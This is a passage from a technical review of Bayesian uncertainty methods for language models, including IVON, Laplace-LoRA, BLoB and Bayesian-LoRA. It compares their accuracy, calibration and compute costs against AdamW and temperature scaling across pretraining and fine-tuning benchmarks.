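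Random variation could also explain the smallest gain. Runs that differ only in random seed end with slightly different losses, and Shen and colleagues give no spread for their GPT-2 scores. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) lists AdamW's validation loss at almost the same three sizes, with margins of ±0.009, ±0.012 and ±0.004 nats. If those margins reflect variation between runs, IVON's gain of 0.011 nats at 125 million weights is about as large as the noise, while its gains on the two larger models are clearly larger. In the same table, Muon beat AdamW by 0.057, 0.042 and 0.041 nats. These gains are larger than IVON's at any size, but the set-ups differ, so the results are only roughly comparable.

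*SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the only repeat of the smallest comparison. The 125-million-weight model, trained again with the same main settings, reached a perplexity of 18.0 with IVON and 18.4 with AdamW. IVON won again, by 0.022 nats, twice its original margin. But AdamW's perplexity had been 18.1 in the earlier paper, and the change of 0.016 nats between its two runs is larger than IVON's original lead. That change could be due to chance or to some small difference in the set-up, but in either case two runs per optimizer are too few to measure a gap this small reliably. The repeat also isn't independent, since Daheim, Möllenhoff and Khan worked on both papers.

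### Posterior correction

Daheim and colleagues reran the comparison to test an improvement to IVON called posterior correction. A minibatch gradient only approximates the gradient over all the data, so posterior correction estimates the error and subtracts it. The method builds on SVRG, a technique other researchers proposed in 2013 for ordinary training.

The method periodically saves a copy of the current posterior and computes a gradient there on a "mega-batch", here ten times the size of a minibatch. For each later minibatch, it computes one gradient at the current posterior and another at the saved copy. Suppose that for one weight, the gradient at the saved copy is 2.0 on the mega-batch and 2.6 on the minibatch. The minibatch gradient is then 0.6 too high. If the minibatch gradient at the current posterior is 2.4, subtracting 0.6 gives a corrected value of 1.8. In practice the method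 subtracts only part of the estimated error, because even a mega-batch is only a sample of the data. IVON can correct its curvature estimates in the same way.

Daheim and colleagues switched the correction on halfway through training, at step 50,000. Validation perplexity dropped at once and ended at 17.4, against 18.0 for plain IVON. This gain of 0.034 nats is larger than any IVON achieved over AdamW in 2024. But each corrected step takes about three times as much gradient computation as a normal one, because it uses two minibatch gradients and a tenth of a mega-batch. The whole run therefore needed about twice as much gradient computation as plain IVON. Tripling IVON's batch size is simpler, and Daheim and colleagues report that it takes the same compute and works about as well. They conclude that the correction doesn't speed up the training of GPT-2.

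The correction was more useful in continued training of the original IVON model on a billion tokens of new educational web text. IVON's original settings didn't carry over to this stage. Plain IVON became less stable at higher learning rates, and its learning rate had to be reduced from 0.3 to 0.04. With the correction and momentum, training was steadier and reached better perplexity than plain IVON, even in the same amount of time.

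### Image classification on ImageNet

Shen and colleagues also used IVON to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, on ImageNet. After 200 passes through the data, IVON's accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for SGD. All three took about 30 hours. IVON was also the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for SGD.

IVON's lead over SGD on ImageNet is more meaningful than its lead over AdamW, because AdamW often does poorly on images. On smaller image datasets AdamW overfitted badly, in one case scoring 47%, compared with 61% for SGD and 63% for IVON. The ImageNet results include spreads of ±0.07 points for IVON and ±0.45 for SGD, while the GPT-2 scores have none. IVON scored 77.3% on ImageNet using only the mean of its posterior, so most of its lead doesn't depend on posterior averaging.

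The length of training seems to matter more. In another experiment in the same paper, Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 100 passes, and IVON reached 75% while AdamW reached 74.7%. They chose IVON's settings partly to make it good at predicting its own test loss, which may have lowered its accuracy. But when Daheim and colleagues trained for 90 passes without that aim, IVON, AdamW and SGD again reached similar accuracy. IVON's advantage on ImageNet therefore appears mainly in very long training on the same images, where resistance to overfitting matters most. The GPT-2 models saw their text only a few times, so the ImageNet result lends little support to IVON's lead on language.

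Shen and colleagues found that IVON works poorly with batch normalization, a standard component of image networks that rescales values within each minibatch, and their ResNet-50 used a different kind of normalization. GPT-2 doesn't use batch normalization, so this drawback doesn't affect it.

### Larger runs and outside tests

The largest variational pretraining run found in an October 2026 search of preprints was still the 773-million-weight model from 2024, and Daheim and colleagues went back to 125 million weights for their pretraining experiments. The search may have missed papers, and companies don't publish all their experiments, so larger runs may exist. Large models usually train with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. Shen and colleagues found that IVON trained stably in that format, so low precision looks like a manageable obstacle to larger runs.

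IVON is also missing from the main independent comparisons of optimizers. Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimizers on models of up to 1.2 billion weights, and Semenov and colleagues tested eleven on models of up to 720 million. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses much larger models, with several billion weights and trillions of training tokens, but compares only SOAP, Muon and AdamW. These benchmarks are meant to find optimizers that train faster, while IVON's main selling point is its estimate of uncertainty, so its absence isn't evidence that it performs badly. But it does mean that every published score for IVON in GPT-2 pretraining comes from the people who developed it.

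An independent test at the smallest model size would take fairly little compute. Three runs of each optimizer at 18.5 hours on eight GPUs would take about 890 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to tune AdamW properly. By comparison, Semenov and colleagues used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours for their benchmark.

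## How Laplace-LoRA adds uncertainty to a fine-tuned model

Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas IVON provides a posterior only if it is used during training. Yang and colleagues presented Laplace-LoRA in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and tested it mainly on LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. It made the model's probabilities far more reliable with little extra training compute, although a much simpler method did nearly as well.

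### LoRA's two small matrices

A layer of a language model multiplies its input a, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a correction made from two small matrices, A and B:

h = W₀a + BAa

In the layers of LLaMA2-7B that LoRA adapts, W₀ is typically a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million weights. Yang and colleagues gave A eight rows and B eight columns, so A reduces the 4,096 inputs to eight numbers and B expands them back to 4,096. The pair, called an adapter, has 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W₀, but the correction can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

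Most of the memory saving comes from the optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, so fine-tuning all of a model with 7 billion weights means storing about 21 billion numbers, including the weights themselves. With LoRA, Adam keeps those averages only for the adapters. Yang and colleagues put adapters on the output layer and on two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different tokens. Together, these adapters contain the 6 million trainable weights.

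### From trained weights to a Gaussian

Call the adapter weights at the end of ordinary fine-tuning θ̂. If they are at the peak of the posterior, the slope there is zero, and a second-order expansion of the log-posterior around them gives

log P(θ | D) ≈ log P(θ̂ | D) − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂)

where H is a matrix that holds the curvature for every pair of weights. The exponential of this expression is a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹. H is the sum of two parts, F + τI. F is the curvature that comes from the data, and τ is the precision of the prior, meaning one divided by its variance. IVON's formula for σ adds up the same two parts, but IVON updates its estimate throughout training and ignores correlations between weights.

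Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without the weight decay that a Gaussian prior implies, so θ̂ isn't quite at the peak. The approximation ignores this.

Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature from the data using the Fisher information, which can't be negative. This is the squared gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the possible answers according to the model's own probabilities. If a question has two options, the model gives one probability p, and a weight changes the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) at rate g, then the question adds p(1 − p)g² to that weight's curvature. This is 0.25g² at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001g² at p = 0.999. A model that has memorised its training answers therefore has very little curvature from the data, and its posterior is wide. The wide posterior is useful because such a model is usually the one that most needs its confidence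 reduced, but its width depends heavily on the prior.

A full F for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues shrink it by ignoring curvature between different matrices, including between A and B of the same adapter, and by using Kronecker factors within each matrix. The gradient of the weight connecting input j to output i is the input's value times the gradient at the output. The curvature for two weights in the same matrix is therefore an average of the product of an input part and an output part. The Kronecker method approximates this by averaging each part separately and multiplying the results, so it needs only one table for pairs of inputs and one for pairs of outputs. For an A matrix with 32,768 weights, the full table would have more than a billion entries, while the two factors have 16.8 million and 64.

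The larger factor is still as big as W₀, so storing it in full would cancel the memory saving from LoRA. Laplace-LoRA therefore stores a low-rank version made of the ten directions with the most curvature. For each training example, the method adds the example's vector to the ten it has stored, recomputes the most important directions and drops the rest, so it never builds the full factor.

This means the data can narrow the Gaussian for an A matrix in at most 80 of its 32,768 directions (the ten stored directions times the eight on the small side). In the rest, the Gaussian stays as wide as the prior. An unusual question that depends on those remaining directions will get a large variance, as it should. But a familiar question may also get a large variance if the ten stored directions miss something the model learned.

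The remaining choice is τ. Laplace-LoRA picks the value with the highest model evidence, which is the probability of the training answers averaged over all the weight settings the prior allows. The evidence is lower when the prior is so weak that most of those settings fit badly, or so strong that the trained weights themselves are improbable. For a single weight, the evidence is highest when the prior variance equals the square of the trained weight plus the posterior variance. If the trained weight is 0.3 and F is 100, τ is about 10. The calculation uses only the training data, so it needs no held-out examples.

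### From the Gaussian to a probability

The obvious way to predict would be to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw. Yang and colleagues linearize the network instead, because earlier work had commonly found that this predicts better. They treat each logit as a straight-line function of the adapter weights near θ̂:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂)

J contains the gradient of each logit for the question x with respect to the adapter weights. Since θ is Gaussian and the formula is linear in θ, the logits are Gaussian too. Their mean is the fine-tuned model's original logits, and their covariance is JΣJᵀ, where Σ = H⁻¹. Finally, the method draws many sets of logits from this distribution, converts each set into probabilities and averages the probabilities.

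Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question with a single logit of 4. Standard fine-tuning converts this to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98. If the Laplace calculation gives the logit a variance of 9, its standard deviation is 3. The probability is 0.999 one standard deviation up, at a logit of 7, but only 0.73 one standard deviation down, at a logit of 1. Because the probability falls more than it rises, averaging over the possible logits lowers it. A common approximation to this average divides the logit by √(1 + π·9/8), about 2.13, before converting it to a probability, which gives 0.87. Direct averaging gives almost the same figure.

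The variance depends on the question. A second question with the same logit of 4 but a variance of 0.25 would keep a probability of about 0.98. In a two-option question, averaging does not move the probability across 0.5, so the method changes the model's confidence but not its answer. With more options, the answer can occasionally change.

### Results on LLaMA2-7B

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six datasets, each with fewer than 10,000 training questions. Two are versions of Winogrande, the common-sense test with two options. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA ask school science questions, mostly with four options, and BoolQ asks true-or-false questions about a passage. After 5,000 training steps, the scores with standard fine-tuning and with Laplace-LoRA were:

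| Dataset | Accuracy (%), standard → Laplace | ECE (points), standard → Laplace | NLL, standard → Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 67.4 → 67.3 | 31.2 → 2.1 | 3.15 → 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 → 65.3 | 31.0 → 7.4 | 3.28 → 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 → 85.1 | 13.4 → 5.4 | 1.26 → 0.49 |
| Winogrande-medium | 73.4 → 73.4 | 23.0 → 7.4 | 1.51 → 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 → 78.9 | 16.1 → 6.4 | 0.99 → 0.65 |
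| BoolQ | 86.1 → 86.1 | 4.0 → 2.1 | 0.35 → 0.34 |

The improvements are very large on the smaller datasets. On both versions of Winogrande, the standard model's NLL was worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip, and Laplace-LoRA brought it below that. The gain on BoolQ was tiny, probably because there was little to fix. Each step used four questions, so in 5,000 steps the model went through ARC-Challenge about 18 times but BoolQ only about twice. Much of what Laplace-LoRA corrects here seems to be overconfidence from training repeatedly on a small dataset.

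Other ways of averaging over weights helped less. An average of three separately fine-tuned adapters still had an ECE of 24.7 on Winogrande-small. A Laplace approximation for the output layer's adapter alone did little better, at 22.8, because nearly all the uncertainty in the logits came from earlier layers. Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring the correlations between weights, but the results became erratic, with much lower accuracy on the two ARC datasets, so the Kronecker factors seem worth computing.

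The results on a second model, Mistral-7B, were more mixed. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest or tied for the lowest NLL on all six datasets, but on ARC-Easy the ECE rose from 8.5 to 21.6. The model got 89.4% of those questions right, so overconfidence could explain at most 10.6 points of that ECE. Most of it must have come from underconfidence, which suggests that the posterior chosen using the evidence was too wide. NLL still fell from 0.75 to 0.48, so by that measure the result was better than the original overconfidence, but a user who needed accurate percentages would have been worse off.

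### Temperature scaling

The alternative that most challenges the case for Laplace-LoRA is temperature scaling, which isn't Bayesian. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize NLL on held-out data. A temperature of 2.13 turns a logit of 4 into a probability of 0.87, the same as the approximation in the example. But it gives that probability for every question with a logit of 4, whether or not the training data cover the question well.

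Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling by setting aside 20% of the training questions as a validation set, which they used both to choose the temperature and to tune Laplace-LoRA's prior precision. Laplace-LoRA had the lower NLL on all six datasets, but by only 0.01 to 0.05. On five of them, temperature scaling achieved between 85% and 99% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement over standard fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA also had the lower ECE on five datasets, including Winogrande-small (7.8 against 12.8), but on ARC-Challenge it had the higher ECE (7.5 against 4.6).

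They reply that Laplace-LoRA doesn't need the validation set, which helps when training data are scarce. The fairest test uses each method as intended, with Laplace-LoRA trained on all the data and temperature scaling on 80%. Yang and colleagues published both sets of scores but didn't make this comparison. Laplace-LoRA has the lower NLL on four of the six datasets, and its biggest lead is on the smallest, Winogrande-small (0.60 against 0.68). Temperature scaling does better on ARC-Easy (0.43 against 0.49) and Winogrande-medium (0.58 against 0.63), although here it also had a validation set for deciding when to stop training. The argument therefore holds for very small datasets but is weak elsewhere.

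Later work has weakened the case for Laplace-LoRA as a calibration tool. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) benchmarked Bayesian fine-tuning methods in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* and concluded that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier is probably better off collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling. They point out that newer models can often answer the usual test questions correctly before fine-tuning. In one of their examples, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When fine-tuning teaches a model so little, they argue, the Bayesian version becomes a compute-intensive way to recalibrate it. Temperature scaling also remains a standard baseline for models trained on human preferences, as in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026).

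Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every question, whether or not the training data cover it, so the Bayesian method should have its biggest advantage on unfamiliar material.

### Questions from other subjects

Yang and colleagues took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested it on the ARC questions, which are similar, and on four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options. Without a validation set, Laplace-LoRA cut the ECE from 22.2 to 8.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 34.2 to 15.8 on computer science. The ECE fell less on law, from 35.2 to 24.7. Laplace-LoRA made the model less overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, but on three of the four its probabilities were still worse than giving each option 25%, which would score an NLL of 1.39. The model's NLL was 1.74 on law (down from 2.12), 1.58 on engineering and 1.50 on health.

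Temperature scaling is a more telling comparison, and Laplace-LoRA's advantage over it was modest. When both methods were tuned on a validation set, Laplace-LoRA was clearly better calibrated on the two ARC datasets. On the four MMLU subjects the gaps were mostly small, and temperature scaling had the lower NLL on law (1.65 against 1.68). The version of Laplace-LoRA that covers only the output layer beat both on law, with an NLL of 1.49, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fuller posterior gives better uncertainty estimates. Yang and colleagues note that tuning this version on validation data gives the last layer far more variance than they would expect under Bayes' rule, so it seems to work partly by lowering confidence, much as temperature scaling does.

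Samplawski and colleagues ran a similar test with a model that answers questions about medical images. When they added heavy noise to the images, the model with standard fine-tuning stayed confident in its wrong answers. With Laplace-LoRA and the other Bayesian methods, the model was much more uncertain, but temperature scaling was again competitive. They also used each method's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, which depends on how uncertainty differs between questions. Most of the Bayesian methods helped, but Laplace-LoRA didn't. The researchers suspect that the very small training sets gave it a poor estimate of the curvature.

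### Training and prediction costs

Laplace-LoRA added 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B. Yang and colleagues put the extra time at about 10%, with measurements ranging from 2% on Winogrande to 14% on OpenBookQA. They estimated the curvature ten times during each run to test the method at ten points. A user would need only one estimate, at the end, which they expect to add about 1%. That is far less than the 19–23% that IVON added to GPT-2 pretraining, though fine-tuning is a much smaller job to begin with.

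Prediction takes more computation, because J requires a separate gradient for every possible answer. Samplawski and colleagues measured memory use at prediction time on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and Laplace-LoRA's grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Laplace-LoRA also took longer per prediction than standard fine-tuning.

A multiple-choice question needs only a few gradients, but a model writing open-ended text chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, which for LLaMA2 has 32,000 entries. A full linearized prediction would need 32,000 gradients of 6 million numbers each, or 192 billion numbers, for every token. Restricting the calculation to the most likely tokens would leave out part of the distribution, and sampling weights and running the network repeatedly would give up linearization. The results on LLaMA2-7B are therefore weak evidence of how well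 the method would work for a model that writes explanations.

### Whether pretraining needs Bayes

Yang and colleagues base their doubts about Bayesian pretraining on evidence from 2022 and 2023 that large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated. More recent work mostly supports that finding.

In the broadest test, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each open-ended question, they drew 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models without further training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that the pretrained version of Llama 2, the model family Yang and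 colleagues used, was well calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by being less confident in those cases. Pretraining reduces the loss on an enormous amount of text, so it is unlikely to leave such a simple error uncorrected. This reasoning concerns the loss on new text, so it doesn't apply to a model trained 18 times on the same thousand questions. That model's training loss keeps falling as its confidence rises, even when its answers to new questions get no better.

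Calibration can also fail for reasons other than too little data. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model, the version trained further on preferences was badly overconfident and less well calibrated than the supervised fine-tuned one. Asking pretrained models to reason step by step made them underconfident on mathematics. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that post-training harms calibration, including findings that the models used to score answers often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. A posterior over adapter weights is a natural remedy for too little data, but it is much less clear that it would fix a training signal that rewards confidence.

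One result seems to contradict the general pattern. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, a model had an NLL of 1.66 on Winogrande before they fine-tuned it, far worse than a coin flip. But they used instruction-tuned image models, and if the text model had also gone through post-training, the result would fit the pattern.

Good calibration is a weaker reason to skip Bayesian pretraining than it first appears, because a calibrated model can still have learned little. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to recalibrate 45 pretrained checkpoints and lowered their loss by less than 0.34%, which is strong evidence that such models are calibrated. But they also give the example of a calibrated model that predicts each word at its overall frequency, whatever the context.

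Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this kind of ignorance by measuring how much separately trained models of the same size disagree. The disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow, and their fitted curves imply that models with ten times as many weights would still disagree about 63–76% as much. Some uncertainty that posterior averaging could reveal therefore survives pretraining, at least at the sizes they studied. They also found that models disagree much less when they share most of their training before splitting off, and conclude that methods built around a single trained solution miss part of the uncertainty.

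Laplace-LoRA estimates uncertainty only over the adapter weights, which make up under 0.1% of LLaMA2-7B, and treats the remaining weights as exactly known. If the pretrained model has learned something false, every sample from the posterior starts with the same error, and the samples can differ on it only through their adapter weights.

Even the uncertainty Laplace-LoRA does measure may not respond to data as it should. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, on increasingly large portions of two datasets and measured its uncertainty with Laplace-LoRA. The uncertainty stayed flat, although a posterior should normally narrow as evidence accumulates. They think the fine-tuning data added little because the model had already been pretrained on so much text. Alternatively, the prior may have set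 most of the posterior's width, since the low-rank curvature lets the data narrow only a few directions. Varying the prior and the number of stored directions could help separate the two explanations.

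## Variational fine-tuning of adapters and how it compares

Laplace-LoRA fits its Gaussian around the weights after training, so the uncertainty doesn't affect which weights training finds. Variational fine-tuning learns the centre and width of each Gaussian together. The two main methods are BLoB, from 2024, and IVON-LoRA, from 2025. Both make fine-tuned models much less overconfident. In the one direct comparison, IVON-LoRA was more accurate and BLoB was better calibrated.

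### BLoB's single random matrix

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *BLoB* that estimating uncertainty only after training is bound to give a poorer posterior. Their method builds on Bayes by Backprop (Blundell and colleagues, 2015), which learns a mean and a width for every weight by ordinary gradient descent. Combining it directly with LoRA gave poor results, so they made several changes.

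The most important change is that only A gets a distribution. B remains a point estimate because LoRA starts it at zero, which makes the correction BA zero and leaves the pretrained model unchanged. If B's weights were random with a mean of zero, the correction would still be zero on average, but not in any single draw. Suppose A has reduced the input to eight numbers of size 1, and each weight in B has a standard deviation of 0.1. Every output of the layer then carries noise of about 0.1 × √8, or 0.28, before the model has learned anything. Averaging this noise away would take an impractical number of samples. If B is instead a point estimate that starts at zero, noise in A has no effect at first, and its effect grows only as B does.

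Keeping B fixed also halves the extra memory and makes the posterior over the adapted layer's weights Gaussian, because each entry of BA is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian entries of A. Entries in the same column of BA depend on the same entries of A, so they are correlated, which a separate Gaussian for each weight of the full matrix couldn't represent.

BLoB also uses flipout. Normally all the examples in a minibatch share one random draw of the weights, so an unlucky draw distorts the whole gradient. Flipout randomly flips the signs of the noise separately for each example, which makes the gradient steadier with little extra computation.

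### IVON-LoRA and its pruning step

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, replaced AdamW with IVON and left the rest of the fine-tuning code almost unchanged. IVON-LoRA learns a Gaussian for every weight in both A and B. Its settings imply a starting width of only 0.01 to 0.02 per weight, which is probably why noise in B does little harm. The product of the two matrices isn't Gaussian, as Cong and colleagues acknowledge, but it's easy to sample.

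IVON adds very little training time when fine-tuning adapters. On a consumer graphics card, the main computation for one training step took 167 milliseconds, drawing the random weights took another 1.0 millisecond, and the optimizer's update took 0.5. IVON added far more time to GPT-2 pretraining, where it had to draw noise for every weight in the model.

After training, IVON-LoRA sets the 10% of weights with the highest variance in each matrix to zero. High variance goes with low curvature, so removing these weights should do little damage. This rule is fairly crude because it ignores the size of the weights. Near a minimum, removing a weight θ raises the loss by about ½hθ², where h is the curvature, so IVON-LoRA may remove a large weight and keep a tiny one with higher curvature, even when removing the tiny one would raise the loss less.

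The rule still worked well in practice. Cong and colleagues pruned between 0% and 50% of the weights and found that removing a small share clearly improved calibration, with little or no loss of accuracy. Pruning by variance was also consistently better than pruning at random. A pruned weight stays at zero in every sample, so pruning removes the largest sources of noise along with the weights. That helps performance, but it is an odd way to treat a posterior, because it discards uncertainty where the method found the most.

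### Six datasets with short answers

In June 2025, Cong and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion weights. They used the same six datasets as Yang and colleagues and trained five times with each method. The table gives averages over the datasets. "Mean only" models ran once per question, using the centre of the posterior. The sampled versions averaged ten runs per question.

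| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

With sampling, IVON-LoRA is 2.3 points more accurate than BLoB, but its ECE is almost twice as high. Sampling improves BLoB's calibration but lowers its accuracy. On the medium version of Winogrande, its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 73.1%, compared with 77.7% for AdamW. Sampling barely lowered IVON-LoRA's accuracy, but it also improved calibration less. A user who wants to limit compute at prediction time might reasonably prefer BLoB's mean alone, which was about as well calibrated as ten samples from IVON-LoRA.

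IVON-LoRA's weak average NLL comes from three datasets. On Winogrande-small it scored 1.04, far worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip, even though it answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. It scored 0.73 on Winogrande-medium, slightly worse than a coin flip, and clearly trailed BLoB on ARC-Challenge. AdamW was also most overconfident on these three. On the other datasets, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, IVON-LoRA averaged 0.40, the same as BLoB. The batches were twice as large as in Yang's experiments, so the model went through ARC-Challenge about 36 times. IVON-LoRA's posterior is much narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes, and probably too narrow to undo the overconfidence from so much repetition.

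The accuracy gains were also uneven. IVON-LoRA beat AdamW by 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 2.2 on Winogrande-small, but scored 0.8 points lower on BoolQ. This suggests that IVON-LoRA helps mainly by limiting overfitting on small datasets.

Cong and all five co-authors had also worked on the original IVON paper, so they were testing their own method. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW but ran Laplace-LoRA and BLoB mostly with the settings from those methods' published code. More tuning might have helped both. Still, the comparison doesn't look badly slanted, since their own method came last of the three main Bayesian methods on calibration.

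The more serious problem is that the comparisons leave out temperature scaling, which a user could also apply to a model trained with IVON. For someone with held-out data, better accuracy may matter more than better calibration, because calibration is easier to fix after training. Testing each method with temperature scaling would show how much of the trade-off between accuracy and calibration remains.

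### Unfamiliar subjects and an outside test

IVON-LoRA's disadvantage in calibration nearly disappeared on unfamiliar material. Cong and colleagues tested the models they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with questions from college chemistry, physics, biology, computer science and mathematics. IVON-LoRA had an average NLL of 1.27, compared with 1.29 for BLoB, 1.37 for Laplace-LoRA and 2.16 for AdamW. The three Bayesian methods all had an ECE of about 12, while AdamW's was 34.2. But assigning equal probabilities to all four options would give an NLL of 1.39, so even IVON-LoRA was only slightly better than that by this measure.

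A researcher outside the IVON team has confirmed the gains over AdamW on a different kind of task. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, such as which marine mammal is calling. Over ten runs, average accuracy on three sets of questions was almost the same with IVON (80.4%) as with AdamW (80.1%). IVON reduced the ECE from 16.2 to 10.0 and the NLL from 0.88 to 0.62, without any pruning.

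The paper also measured how much this helps when the model may decline to answer. With a tolerated error rate of 5%, the model trained with AdamW could answer 42% of the questions and the one trained with IVON 58%. The IVON result came from averaging eight samples. With four or fewer, the model could do worse than with the mean alone. The paper doesn't compare IVON with BLoB or Laplace-LoRA, so it doesn't show which Bayesian method is best.

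### Bayesian-LoRA's small random core

BLoB and IVON-LoRA give each random weight its own independent noise. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, January 2026, later at the machine learning conference ICML) uses far fewer random numbers. Its method borrows from sparse Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and exact calculations with one soon require too much computation as the data grow. The sparse version summarises what the data imply in a small set of "inducing" variables and calculates everything else from them.

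Bayesian-LoRA gives each adapter matrix its own inducing matrix U, which has nine rows and nine columns in the main experiments. Learned matrices on either side expand U to the full size of A or B:

average of A given U = T₁ U T₂

The method then adds a small amount of noise. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, A has 36,864 weights. Apart from the noise, the 81 numbers in U determine how all these weights vary, so the weights move together. The method passes U through a normalizing flow, an invertible function learned during training, to get a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian. Without the flow, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 81.6% to 79.0%.

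If U has only one possible value and there is no added noise, the method becomes standard LoRA. Lin and colleagues checked this by training a version with almost no randomness. Its ECE on OpenBookQA was 9.8, the same as standard LoRA's, while the full method's was 5.7.

In a comparison with eight other methods on LLaMA2-7B, Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five of the six usual datasets and the lowest NLL on four. It reduced the ECE on Winogrande-small from 30.8 to 4.9. But its NLL there was 0.79, again worse than the 0.693 of a coin flip, while BLoB scored 0.63 and temperature scaling 0.68. A perfectly calibrated model can't do worse than a coin flip on two-option questions, so Bayesian-LoRA probably made a small number of extremely confident mistakes that barely affected its ECE. A separate search for a better learning rate and weight decay brought the NLL down to 0.55.

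The comparison may unfairly favour Bayesian-LoRA. Lin and colleagues trained it with label smoothing, which itself discourages overconfidence by setting the target for the right answer slightly below 100%. They write that all methods shared the same settings, but many of their scores for Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published, including the ECEs of 7.8 and 12.8 on Winogrande-small. This suggests that Lin and colleagues reused the older results, which probably came from training without label smoothing. If so, some of the improvement could come from the smoothing rather than the posterior.

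Lin and colleagues report that training took 1.23 times as long as standard LoRA and used almost no extra memory. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million. A lay summary of *Bayesian-LoRA* on the ICML website describes this as "almost no extra cost" but doesn't mention prediction, which took 2.8 times as long as standard LoRA with four samples. On the same test, Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long and BLoB 6.3 times.

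Several other methods are designed to get a posterior over adapters with less computation. SWAG-LoRA, which Onal, Flöge and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a Gaussian to the weight settings that ordinary training passes through. Training-Free Bayesianization, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), starts from a finished adapter and searches for the widest Gaussian around it that doesn't noticeably hurt performance. ScalaBL does variational learning in a small subspace of each adapter, so, like Bayesian-LoRA, it needs few random numbers. None of the three appears in Cong's comparison or in the main comparison by Lin and colleagues, so their results are hard to rank against the ones above.

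### From short answers to generated text

The calibration results so far all come from questions with a fixed set of short answers. The model chooses a letter or a word such as "true", and its confidence is the probability it gives to that choice. When a model writes an explanation, it makes hundreds of such choices, and many different texts can express the same answer. There is much less evidence about calibration on this kind of task.

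Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common final number as the answer. The model fine-tuned with AdamW got 66.9% of the problems right. With IVON-LoRA, it got 68.3% right using only the mean weights, and 68.7% when they sampled four sets of weights and generated eight solutions with each.

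GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so IVON-LoRA solved 24 more than AdamW, and only five came from sampling the posterior. Cong and colleagues give no spread for these scores, and a difference of five problems could easily be chance. Sampling helped more when they generated more solutions. With 512 per problem, from 64 weight settings, IVON-LoRA's lead over AdamW grew to 3.7 points. These gains depended on pruning, which improved accuracy with and without sampling. Cong and colleagues suggest that random changes to the most uncertain weights can badly disrupt the model.

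When the same model was fine-tuned to write short pieces of Python code, IVON-LoRA showed no clear gain over AdamW. It did slightly better on two measures of similarity to a reference solution and slightly worse on two others. The two experiments show that variational learning can help a model write correct solutions, but neither measured calibration, so they don't show whether it also helps the model judge how likely a solution is to be correct.

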